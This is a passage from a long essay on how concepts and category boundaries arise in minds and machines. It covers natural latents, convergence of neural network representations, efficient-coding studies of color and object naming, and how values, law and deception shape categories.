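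This remedy also has a limit. Suppose Alice's latent is (a, d), where d is a fourth coin that she believes in but that affects nothing either of them can see. (a, d) mediates just as well as a alone, and Alice makes the same predictions as Bob, but he cannot recover d from any observation. Categories that refer to nothing raise this difficulty, which is part of the pointers problem.

The assumption that both minds make the same predictions is also demanding. A machine might predict illnesses that a radiologist cannot predict from the same scans. The theorem then does not cover the scans and the illnesses together. It can still apply to a narrower set of observations on which the two agree, because X₁ and X₂ need not include everything that either mind models. The published error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the two minds' predictions agree exactly.

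### What the 2023 critique got right

Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized the theory two years before this theorem appeared, and the theorem answers only some of their objections. One objection was that earlier results described what survives at infinite distance, while the abstractions people use work at modest distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed completely, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than expected. The 2025 theorem handles two finite observables and bounds the errors, so this objection is now much weaker.

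Their objection about how minds store information still stands. The theorem guarantees only that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and that function could be hopelessly difficult to compute. Cryptographers, for example, use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so someone who holds a message scrambled this way technically has all the information in it but cannot read it. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and replied that it had become the main subject of the work. It may be the most important gap for anyone hoping to find human categories inside a neural network, since they would need a translation they can compute.

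Wentworth resisted the objection that everything depends on how one divides the world into variables. But Chan and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right of it, so each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. A physicist could instead describe them by their center of mass and the distance between them, and these two numbers may share no information. The three coins are similar. The observables (a, b) and (a, c) contain four readings, which one could regroup as (a, a) and (b, c). These new observables are independent, so "a" is no longer a natural latent.

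Wentworth answered that the world has a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally. It makes little sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space, and how one describes each patch internally doesn't affect the result. One critic remained doubtful, arguing that a center of mass is a reasonable variable even though it mixes the positions of many separate particles. Locality seems a good enough guide for gases and gears, but it is less clear how it would divide a marriage or a market, where distance in space has little to do with who affects whom.

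They also objected that no theorem showed that the surviving summaries were small or formed a discrete set. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited about the first claim. The 2025 result does not show that the summaries are small either. If a string of a billion coins replaces the coin a and appears in both observables, the whole string is a natural latent, but no human could use it as a concept.

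Finally, they worried that the hypothesis had led to so few experiments, even though its author regards it as empirical. Wentworth replied that there had been some fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that the aim was to reach the right answer quickly rather than to build a defensible case. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the hypothesis. Most of the published evidence has come from people who were comparing neural networks for other reasons.

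### Whether networks converge

*Natural Latents* treats convergence as usual in practice, partly on the basis of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. Their most striking evidence was that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways.

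The test behind this claim uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image, researchers find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions with the language model, and count how many of the ten match. Other scores use the distances between all the items at once. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA).

The EPFL report mentioned earlier is based on *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which found that a network's size alone can raise such scores. The more numbers a network uses to represent each item, the higher its CKA score against an unrelated network. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Counting neighbors is much less vulnerable, since with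 ten neighbors among 1,024 items, chance produces an overlap of about 1% however many numbers the network uses per item.

To correct for luck, the team shuffled the pairs so that images no longer went with their captions, repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. These correlations measure how steadily similarity rises with ability, not what share of neighbors the models have in common. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are increasingly similar in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They named this the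 Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 dispute how local the agreement is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using links with the shortest possible total length. Larger models agreed more on these trees, which the paper takes as evidence that they share structure across the whole collection. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

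Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, then showed that every such tree must contain the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and that these links made up about 88% of the overlap between the models' trees. The rest of the overlap was greater than chance but did not clearly grow with model size. So the trees add less to the neighbor counts than they appear to. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction that had removed the global trend can mislead, because the chance score it subtracts can grow faster with model size than the score itself. In one family of language models, this turned a clear upward trend (0.68) into a steep downward one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

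Shi and colleagues also re-examined a study by Koepke and colleagues, who had enlarged the test to a million image–caption pairs and found that the overlap in neighbors collapsed. This happened partly because the ten nearest items among a million are far closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. If the number of neighbors grows with the collection to always cover about the nearest 1%, the overlap stays much steadier.

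The neighbor results are the useful ones for teaching a category. If a machine and a person agree on which things are most like a particular apple, both will extend a label for that apple to roughly the same things, even if they disagree about how different an apple is from a chair. The collapse at finer scales is a reason to expect trouble with close distinctions and boundary cases. None of these scores measures mediation or redundancy, so they cannot show that the models share natural latents.

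Two networks can learn the same things even if the distances between items differ from one network to the other. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which two learners are trained toward different objectives. With enough data, the order of the distances is the same in both learners, so every item has the same neighbors, but the distances themselves never match. In a second simplified model, two training runs on the same data produce different distances because they start from different random values. More data does not remove this difference, but a common training technique called weight decay does. Some of these predictions failed when the team tested them on networks outside the simplified conditions, so the proofs show that these results are possible, not that they are typical.

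### Why they might converge

Vision and language models may agree because of the world's structure, or because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so evidence from other sources is especially valuable. In *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, Kakar reports that independently developed models for simulating materials learned the same underlying chemical patterns. Photographers' habits cannot explain that similarity, though the models' shared task might.

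Comparisons with brains are harder to interpret. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compares 630 models with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. Models that performed better also matched the brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The match is interesting because brains and neural networks learn very differently. But here too, one of the two minds is human and the other learned largely from human material, so the result is better evidence about communication between people and current machines than about minds in general.

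The May 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* traces agreement between minds to similar pressures and counts natural latents as one important reason for it. On its account, the agreement may still break down when the design or the training changes. Its best evidence concerns the image classifiers that mistake a slightly altered apple for a toaster. Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to be consistent across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the changes that made them classify a cloud as a mountain added a dark outline and turned the white of the cloud into snow. The training photographs were the same as before, so the human-like category depended on a feature of the design as well as on the data.

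A commenter on the essay objects that nearly every mind is under the pressures that matter most, which are to predict well and to use few resources. If so, "convergent" and "natural" abstractions would be hard to tell apart. The toaster example suggests otherwise, since the ordinary classifiers were under both pressures and still drew the boundary where no person would. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could answer, as Wentworth did about the grid game, that the classifiers were not yet capable enough.

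Another commenter proposes comparing two learners by training one on the other's answers, then checking whether they still agree on cases the training did not cover. Ordinary photographs would be too easy a test, because the original classifiers passed it. The informative cases are the altered apples, where two categories that had seemed identical turn out to differ.

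## How limited memory and vocabulary shape human categories

People can tell apart far more colors than they have everyday names for. Someone who can distinguish dozens of greens will still ask a friend to pass "the green one". Using few names saves memory but discards information. Where "green" stops also depends partly on which other color words the speaker knows. A machine with a larger vocabulary might draw the line elsewhere, and neither the machine nor the speaker would be wrong about light.

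### The price of a word

The information bottleneck, which the physicist and computer scientist Naftali Tishby proposed with two colleagues in 1999, puts a price on each distinction that a vocabulary makes. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, applied it to a speaker who sees a color and a listener who hears only her word for it. The lower this score, the more efficient the vocabulary:

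F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

M is what the speaker has in mind. Because people perceive colors imprecisely, it is a spread of probabilities over neighboring shades. W is the word she chooses, and U is the actual color. The first term, I(M;W), is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits the word carries about M. The second, I(W;U), is its accuracy, the number of bits the listener gains about the color. β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth relative to a bit of complexity.

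Accuracy cannot exceed complexity, because the word depends on the color only through what the speaker has in mind. If β is 1 or less, no distinction adds enough accuracy to justify its complexity, so the best vocabulary is a single word for everything. As β grows, the best vocabulary becomes finer, until every shade has its own word.

Suppose there are only four shades, two reds and two blues, all equally common. The speaker never confuses red with blue, but she is only 75% sure which red or which blue she is looking at.

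| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Score F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | 2 − 1.19β |

The first bit of complexity adds one bit of accuracy, but the second adds only 0.19 bits, because the speaker is often wrong about the exact shade. Of these three vocabularies, the one with "red" and "blue" is best when β is between 1 and about 5.3, and the one that names every shade is best when β is higher.

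The formula also predicts blurred boundaries. In an optimal vocabulary, the probability of using word w for meaning m is proportional to:

q(w) × exp(−β × D)

Here q(w) is how often speakers use the word overall, and D measures how far the listener's interpretation of it is from what the speaker has in mind. For a typical green, one word has a much smaller D than any other, so nearly everyone uses it. For a turquoise, "green" and "blue" may fit about equally well, so people who disagree about what to call it may be using an efficient vocabulary correctly.

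### Color words

The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialized societies name 330 color chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English and compared each language with the best possible vocabulary. They used a standard model of human color vision, in which the distance between two nearby colors reflects how different they look. On average, a language fell short of the theoretical limit by only 0.18 bits. The best-fitting β averaged about 1.03 across languages, so accuracy seems to matter only slightly more than simplicity.

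To test whether almost any vocabulary would come close to the limit, the team made 39 altered versions of each language's vocabulary by shifting all its categories around the color wheel together. This kept the categories' shapes but moved "red", for example, onto other hues. The real vocabulary was more efficient than every altered version in 93% of the languages, and more efficient than most of them in the rest.

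The calculation also needs an estimate of how often people talk about each color. The researchers inferred this from the naming data, which could have favored the human vocabularies, but they tested each language with an estimate based on other languages. When they assumed that people need all colors equally often, the average gap rose to 0.24 bits. They used one estimate for every culture, so the study does not show how a particular people's needs shape their words. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) take up that question in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* and conclude that both matter.

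As β rises, the best vocabulary gains categories in roughly the order that the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the growth of color vocabularies. The model places Dyimini, a language of Côte d'Ivoire, and Agarabi, which has a similar color system, just beyond the point where blue first appears. Dyimini has a clear blue category, while Agarabi speakers agree less about blue. The model does worse with the simplest vocabularies, because it predicts an early word for yellow when the main categories in those languages are black, white and red.

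However, efficiency does not determine a single set of color words. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by picking random central colors and grouping similar shades around them. About 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey, yet these were typically more efficient than the human ones. The original study's comparison with shifted vocabularies was therefore limited. It shows that human categories fit the uneven shape of color space, but many other arrangements fit it at least as well.

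Carlsson and colleagues simulated generations of small neural networks to find out why people ended up with the color naming systems they have. Each generation learned color names from the previous generation's examples, then used them in a game where a listener had to identify the speaker's color. Learning without the game produced vocabularies that were too simple, and about 6% of them collapsed into a single word. Playing the game without passing the words on produced vocabularies more complex than any in the survey. When the networks did both, their vocabularies stayed within the human range of complexity and tended to resemble those of real languages, even when the networks could have used 100 words.

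These networks did not have human brains or bodies, though their color space came from human vision. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) traced the efficiency of such vocabularies to the use of separate words and concluded that it does not require human biology. A machine that communicates in words may therefore face similar pressure to simplify. But it could simplify using different categories, so it cannot infer from efficiency alone where English speakers divide blue from green.

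### Containers and animals

Bottles, jars and boxes differ in more ways than colors do, and their names overlap. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues analyzed the names that Dutch and French speakers gave to 192 photographs of household containers. They estimated which containers seem alike from how 65 other Dutch speakers had sorted the same photographs into piles.

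The naming system of people who spoke only Dutch was 0.16 bits from the limit, and that of people who spoke only French was 0.18. The researchers also made 10,000 artificial systems for each language by shuffling which containers received which names. These averaged 0.29 bits from the limit for Dutch and 0.31 for French, and every one was less efficient than the real language. This test is weaker than the one that shifted color categories, because a shuffled vocabulary can give a milk bottle and a cardboard box the same name, and any sensible grouping should be more efficient than that. The real systems' small distance from the limit is better evidence, although Dutch and French speakers share much of their material culture.

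Bilingual speakers were about as efficient as the others, but their two vocabularies were more alike. This overlap could save memory for someone who keeps two sets of names. But the estimated saving was only 0.16% of the complexity, so this explanation depends on small savings adding up across many kinds of words.

Zaslavsky and colleagues used 757 features, such as "is big" and "is edible", that Dutch speakers had listed for 113 kinds of animal. They used familiarity to estimate how often people need to mention each kind. The most efficient vocabulary with two categories separates fish from everything else. With three, it adds a category of worms and insects, much like the casual sense of "bug". With four, it separates birds from mammals.

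The order in which the animal categories appear partly matches Brown's evidence that languages tend to name fish, birds and snakes before other broad groups. But worms and insects appear too early and snakes never get their own category, perhaps because the features came from people in Belgium or the Netherlands, where snakes matter little. The researchers could compare only this order because they lacked detailed animal-naming data from many languages. Direct measurements of how close human vocabularies are to the limit cover colors and containers.

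### Typicality inside a category

People readily call a penguin a bird, even though it is not a typical one, because no other common word fits it better. An atypical member of a category is therefore not necessarily a boundary case. A machine can correctly identify which things people call birds but misjudge which birds they consider good examples, or the reverse.

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate how typical items are of their categories, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitized three of these collections of ratings, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the ratings with embeddings from more than 40 language models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training).

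The team first grouped the items by their embeddings, using as many groups as there were human categories. They scored agreement between the two groupings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. At their best-matching layers, the models scored about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. These scores are somewhat higher than they would be if the layer had been fixed in advance.

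The results for static embeddings, which represent a word before the model has processed any context, are less clear. The paper's main text gives an average agreement of about 0.45, but its appendix lists only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and 0.02 to 0.03 for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. These figures are hard to reconcile with that average.

To test whether models capture typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name. If a model organized birds as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation with human typicality ratings was only 0.12 to 0.16 for the static embeddings of Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed embedding, did better, at 0.35 to 0.44. In most models, embeddings from the layers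 that best separated the categories correlated even less with human ratings.

However, the distance between two embeddings may be a poor measure of what a large model has learned. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations that LLaMA3-70B forms in context to predict people's similarity judgments and their ratings of things on various features. It reports broadly human-like concepts, with differences on some visual features. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian, tested typicality by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to sentences naming a more typical or a less typical member of a category. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was almost 20% higher when the two members differed greatly in typicality than when they were close. Models have evidently learned something about typicality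 that static embeddings do not reveal, but they are less accurate on finer differences.

### Why human categories scored worse

Shani and colleagues also scored how efficient the human categories were. They used a formula related to the information bottleneck, in which lower is again better:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the center of its category)

X is the item and C is its category. The first term is the number of bits that the category reveals about which item it is. The second is how spread out a category's members are in the model's embeddings. With β set to 1, the models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. The researchers concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people accept less compact categories because these support flexible reasoning.

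This result need not contradict the finding that human vocabularies are nearly optimal, because the two teams measured efficiency against different things. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured how much a listener can learn from a word about a color as people see it. Shani and colleagues measured how close together a category's members are in a language model's embeddings. They acknowledge that they had no outside measure of what the categories should help predict, so they used this closeness as a substitute. A category can be useful to people even if its members are spread out in the embeddings, just as grouping children by diet can be useful to a cook even if the children in each group vary widely in height.

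The method also favored the models' clusters. The team formed them with k-means, which tries to minimize the average squared distance from each point to the nearest center. This average is the second term of the score, so almost any other grouping with the same number of categories will do worse on that term, whatever its other merits.

For example, a model might place animals on a line by how often people keep them as pets, with the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the wolf at 10 and the lynx at 11. K-means would group the dog with the cat and the wolf with the lynx. Each animal is then 0.5 from the center of its group, so the average squared distance is 0.25. A zoologist would group the dog with the wolf and the cat with the lynx, which gives an average squared distance of 25. Both groupings have a complexity of one bit, so the scores are 1.25 and 26. The zoologist's grouping scores far worse, even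 though it predicts anatomy and ancestry much better.

Human categories could score better on the first term, which is lower when categories differ in size, but in this study any gain was too small to close the gap. The result therefore gives little evidence that people sacrifice efficiency for richer meaning. A better score also doesn't seem to make a model more capable. Across 13 models, the correlation between L and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only −0.20 and could easily have arisen by chance.

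The color and container studies also favored human categories, though less strongly. The researchers took both the similarities and the estimates of need from people. This is appropriate for testing whether words serve human communication, but it cannot show that the categories would suit a mind with different senses. A fairer comparison would score both groupings on features that neither was built from, such as whether a food spoils outside a refrigerator.

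### Names that language models develop

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to name the 330 color chips in English. The models received each color as red, green and blue values, and those that accept images also received colored squares. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally named colors more like English speakers do, and Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came very close. Many others used simpler naming systems, despite being trained on enormous amounts of English.

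Some of the models that missed the English categories still had human-like categories. Two models' color vocabularies resembled those of little-documented languages in the World Color Survey. All the models did badly when the researchers described the colors by coordinates designed to match human vision, a format that probably appears less often in their training text.

A model could name colors well just by imitating English. To test for a tendency toward efficient naming beyond this imitation, Imel and Zaslavsky gave four of the better models invented words randomly assigned to colors. They described the colors only as lists of "features". Each model learned from a few examples and then named all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Within about four rounds, the random vocabularies had become nearly as efficient as possible. Gemini 2.0 produced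 vocabularies across the full range of complexity found in human languages, but the other three models settled at the simple end of that range.

This is good evidence that the models can do more than repeat familiar color names, but they may still have relied on what they had read about color. In a test of the same method on circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside, Gemini struggled when the circles were presented as numbers but formed orderly categories once it could see pictures of them. Color codes are common on the internet and numerical descriptions of such circles are not, so the color experiment cannot show whether a machine without human training data would develop similar categories. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend with size suggests that newer ones would match English more closely.

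A machine's vocabulary also depends on who it talks to. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of players develop an artificial language for pictures that varied in shape, color and number. Two copies of Llama 3 70B communicated successfully, but their vocabularies were less varied and reused labels more often than those of human pairs. When a person played with the model, their language was closer to those of human pairs.

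Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, found a related problem in small networks that had first learned color names from people. After playing a communication game with a single partner, a network could apply "green" to separate patches of color with other colors in between. Human color categories rarely have such gaps. The pairs still understood each other, so success in the game did not show that their categories were human-like. Playing with many partners reduced the gaps, and giving the networks more examples of rare color words kept their vocabularies from becoming too small.

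### When a human category looks inefficient

If a human category scores badly, the designer should first check which features the score was based on. If it was based on the machine's embeddings, the category may still be very useful for people making predictions, even if it doesn't help the machine make them. The designer can recalculate the score using features people care about, weighting each item by how often people need to discuss it. For example, a home robot might sort containers best by how they fit its gripper, but someone who asks for a bottle probably wants something that pours.

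If the category still merges things that the machine can tell apart, people's limited memory may be the reason, as it is for "bug". The machine can then keep its finer categories for its own predictions and learn which of them people group under one word.

The formula leaves out the effort of teaching people a more efficient word to replace the human one. In the formula, the listener already knows how the speaker uses each word, but a person hearing the machine's new category for the first time does not. The gain in efficiency has to be large enough to justify that effort.

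Some categories will still look wasteful even when we account for limited memory and vocabulary, because people can easily distinguish the things being sorted and have good reason to group them differently. Limited memory is a poor explanation for these categories, so the designer should ask who agreed on their boundaries and who benefits from them.

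## How values, institutions and deception move category boundaries

People call cyanide, hemlock and viper venom poisons because of their effects on the human body. A chemist who knew nothing about living things would have no reason to group them together. In 2008, Yudkowsky used poison as an example to introduce the term "unnatural category", by which he meant a category whose boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. A mind that could remember every molecule would still have to learn what people care about before it could tell which substances they consider poisons.

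### What counts as lethal

You could in principle test whether a substance is a fatal poison by giving it to someone and seeing whether they die. The dose would have to be small enough to kill by disrupting the body's chemistry and not by crushing the person, as a ton of carrots dropped on their head would. The answer depends on the dose, since even water is fatal if someone drinks enough, and on the species. The blogger Zack Davis (2021) points out in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* that theobromine, a chemical in chocolate, is safe for people in normal amounts but can kill a dog. People who agree on what "dead" means can still settle each case by experiment, even when the poisons have little in common chemically.

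Yudkowsky then asks what "dead" means. He imagines a poison that withers a kidney, which he would call dangerous but not lethal because people can live with one kidney. A second poison destroys nearly all of the brain but spares the part that controls breathing, so the body survives as long as a hospital feeds it. He expects people to call this one lethal. Yet both poisons destroy an organ and leave a breathing body, and a doctor could predict the effects of each without deciding which to call lethal. Yudkowsky concludes that the boundary depends on a utility function, a ranking of outcomes by how much someone wants them. People care much more about the brain than about a kidney, and anyone who has to choose between the two poisons can use the word "lethal" to know which one to avoid.

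Partial brain damage is harder to classify. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. A brain scan provides relevant facts, but it cannot show whether removing the tube would be murder unless people already agree on which facts matter morally. Someone who says that she simply is a person because she has human DNA, or simply is not one because her cortex has wasted away, is presenting a moral argument as biology.

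On this account, the most unnatural categories are the things people value for their own sake. Suppose electrodes could permanently stimulate someone's pleasure center. Whether that would be "true happiness" depends on whether one thinks it would be good for the person, and no experiment can answer that.

However, the comparison with the kidney understates how well prediction can distinguish the two cases. Someone who loses a kidney still talks, remembers and goes to work, but almost everything friends could predict about a person depends on the brain. Even a mind with no concern for people would therefore have reason to classify the two victims differently. Values matter most in deciding how much damage counts as death. Yudkowsky's argument still holds for cases like Schiavo's, but this suggests that a category can have a natural core even when its boundary depends on values.

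### Lines that people agree on

The US Tariff Act of 1883 taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. The Nix family, who imported tomatoes through New York, paid the tax under protest and sued the collector of the port for a refund. As Gnepper (2018) recounts, the importers argued that tomatoes are botanically fruit because they grow on vines and contain seeds. The other side pointed out that people eat tomatoes with dinner and never as dessert. Witnesses testified that neither "fruit" nor "vegetables" had a special meaning in the trade.

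In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court unanimously held that tomatoes were vegetables. Justice Gray, writing for the Court, accepted that they are botanically fruit, as cucumbers and peas are, but held that Congress had used "fruit" and "vegetables" in their everyday sense.

Both categories in this case support predictions, the botanical one about flowers and seeds and the kitchen one about what a cook will do. The Court had to decide which one would determine the tax, and studying tomatoes could not have settled that question. After the ruling, importers needed the Court's category to predict their costs.

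A commenter on Wentworth's work suggested that an unnatural category can become natural in this way if influential enough people or machines act on it, because others then need it to predict events far away. Wentworth agreed, and added that a category can also become natural without anyone acting on it. If only one tree survived the destruction of the Earth, most of its DNA sequence would be useless for predicting anything else. But many trees have similar DNA, so the shared sequence is informative about all of them. A tariff category, unlike "copper", stops being informative if people stop relying on it.

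People can also change the things themselves to make a boundary easier or harder to see. Davis describes how American dairy farmers in the late nineteenth century pushed for laws requiring margarine makers to dye it pink, so that nobody would mistake it for butter. Wentworth describes how people can weaken a boundary by producing new things that resemble the old members of a category in some ways but not others, and then arguing over whether they count. Plant-based meat is an example.

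Classifying people can change them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. People, unlike quarks, can find out how others classify them and may act differently as a result. If enough of them do, experts have to revise their description of the group, and people then react to the new description. One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality disorder. When psychiatrists revived the diagnosis around 1970, a patient typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was seventeen, and clinicians had come to expect such numbers.

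Hacking did not conclude that the patients were pretending or that their distress was unreal. Defenders of the diagnosis could reply that clinicians were asking better questions and finding personalities that earlier interviews had missed. Under either explanation, a machine that learned the category from the earliest case records would have made poor predictions about patients ten years later. A system that classifies people needs recent data, and it may need to account for how people respond to its labels.

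### Whether a boundary can be wrong

If people can move a boundary by passing a law, perhaps no boundary can be mistaken. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014) argues for a version of this view in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*. He imagines King Solomon dividing animals between two ministries, one with ships and one with horsemen, and taking no interest in a visitor's news about whale genes. Whether an animal has hair is a fact, but people can negotiate which animals should share a word. Astronomers similarly settled the definition of "planet" at a meeting.

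Alexander compares categories to national borders. At the time of the essay, Turkey owned a tomb about twenty miles inside Syria, because a founding ancestor of the Ottoman Turks was buried there. Alexander argues that a category boundary, like this border, can serve someone's goals well or badly but cannot be factually incorrect.

Alexander wrote the essay mainly to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with. Chromosomes, anatomy and identity usually agree, but when they don't, people have to decide which should determine who is called a man or a woman. He argues that choosing identity is not an error, and that relieving severe distress is a good reason to choose it. In a note he later added at the end, he rejects the idea that people can define words however they like without consequences. He says that, given the facts, only a few definitions are usually plausible,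 and that the drawbacks grow as one moves away from them.

Davis explains in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* that frustration with arguments about transgender issues prompted a series of replies to this essay and others. Davis thinks people have to defend such classifications with evidence and cannot make them true by definition. The replies are mostly about how categories work in general.

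Davis's central objection is that a category is a tool for prediction. If someone on a boat says "there's a dolphin", the others can predict fins, a tail and much else. Changing which things count as dolphins also changes what listeners should predict when they hear the word. Davis thinks the comparison with borders hides this, because nobody uses a country's outline to make such inferences.

That criticism of the comparison is too hasty, because knowing which side of a border you are on does help you predict which police will come if you call and which money the shops will take, though only because governments act on the border. The comparison therefore works quite well for the tariff on vegetables but badly for dolphins, whose anatomy stays the same wherever people draw the line.

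### Guessing a number from one to eight

Davis uses a small calculation to show how one boundary can be better than another. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random, and you have to guess it. You score each guess by its squared error, the square of its distance from the number, so that closer guesses do better. Guessing the mean of the numbers that are still possible gives the lowest average squared error.

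| What you know | Best guess | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Whether the number is odd or even | 4 if odd, 5 if even | 5 |
| Whether it is 1–4 or 5–8 | 2.5 or 6.5 | 1.25 |

If you are guessing a number from 1 to 8 and know that it is between 1 and 4, you guess 2.5. You miss by 0.5 or 1.5, so the squared error averages 1.25. If you know only that the number is odd, it could still be 1 or 7, so your guess of 4 is hardly better than a guess with no hint. Both hints rule out four of the eight numbers and so provide exactly one bit of information, but the first is much more useful because it leaves numbers that are close together.

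The result depends on wanting to know how big the number is. Suppose the numbers are addresses on a street with odd numbers on one side and even numbers on the other. A mail carrier who needs to know which side to walk on should ask whether the number is odd, and the other hint won't help. In a later discussion, Davis also noted that the example's result came entirely from the choice to care about size.

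Davis therefore accepts that values influence categories, but only by determining what people want to predict and how much each kind of mistake matters. Once those are set, the data determine which boundaries work best. "Poison" fits this description, since poisons are scattered when substances are sorted by chemistry but close together when they are sorted by their effect on human health.

"Determine" is somewhat too strong, because several boundaries can be about equally good given the data, as with color words. The data don't determine which of these a community settles on. But most possible boundaries, like the one between odd and even, would be much worse, and Alexander comes close to conceding this in a later note.

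### Who gains from a worse boundary

Someone could simply prefer an awkward boundary and accept worse predictions to have it. Davis asks where such a preference would come from, and answers with a story about a factory where a machine sorts objects. Most are either blue eggs containing the metal vanadium, called bleggs, or red cubes without any, called rubes. The average squared error in predicting an object's color, shape and vanadium content is 13.63 before anyone knows its category. Knowing the ordinary category reduces the error to 1.38, but if the machine uses a contorted boundary that counts some of the cubes as bleggs, knowing the category reduces it only to 4.12.

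The engineer who programs the machine secretly owns part of the company that supplies the objects. The factory pays this supplier $2 for each object that the machine labels a blegg and $1 for each one it labels a rube. In Davis's published code for the example, *calculations for "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"*, the contorted boundary makes the machine label three in every sixteen rubes as bleggs, which raises the average payment to the supplier from $1.44 to about $1.56 per object. As a result, the factory wears out its drills on cubes that contain no vanadium. The engineer could make still more money by labeling everything a blegg, but someone would notice. Davis regards the contorted boundary as a compromise between informing the factory and deceiving it.

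People can weaken a category without meaning any harm. Davis describes an employer who promotes a worker to "Vice President of Sorting" with the same tasks, pay and boss. Suppose a third of all jobs are well paid, and at first exactly those jobs have grand titles. If employers then give grand titles to half of the remaining jobs as a kindness, the share of grandly titled jobs that are well paid drops from 100% to 50%. The information a title gives about pay falls from 0.92 bits to 0.25 bits. Workers may enjoy their new titles for a while, but mainly because they and others still associate such titles with the jobs that used to have them.

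Davis thinks people deceive themselves in a similar way. Someone who longs to be funny could redefine "funny" to include their own jokes. This might make them feel better, but only as long as they still half-believe the old meaning. It would also make them less likely to do things that might make people laugh, such as practicing their timing or studying good comedians.

### When everyone knows the rule

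One reader objected that a boundary deceives nobody if the speaker announces it. If the engineer told the factory that "blegg" included some red cubes, the factory could allow for them and still make accurate predictions.

Davis anticipates this in his essay with a sale of 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars. A dishonest seller writes a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The buyer knows how often sellers lie and so expects a third of the "gold" to be silver. Another seller writes the same receipt but has announced that "gold" includes silver bars with odd serial numbers, of which there are 20. This buyer also expects a third of the "gold" to be silver. Because the receipts, the metal and the buyers' expectations are the same, Davis sees no functional difference between the two sales. When the reader pressed the point, Davis asked whether lying would also stop being deceptive once everyone expected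 it.

This answer shows that announcing a rule doesn't restore the information the category has lost. It doesn't show that announced rules are deceptive, because a listener can sometimes use the rule to recover what is missing. If the second seller's receipt listed the serial numbers, the buyer could tell which even-numbered bars were gold and would be unsure only about the odd-numbered ones. No such detail would help if the seller lied at random. Another reader made a related point about someone who announces that "book" will now also mean a vegan chocolate bar. Listeners would be less sure what to expect when offered a book, but far better off than if the word could also mean a few random objects.

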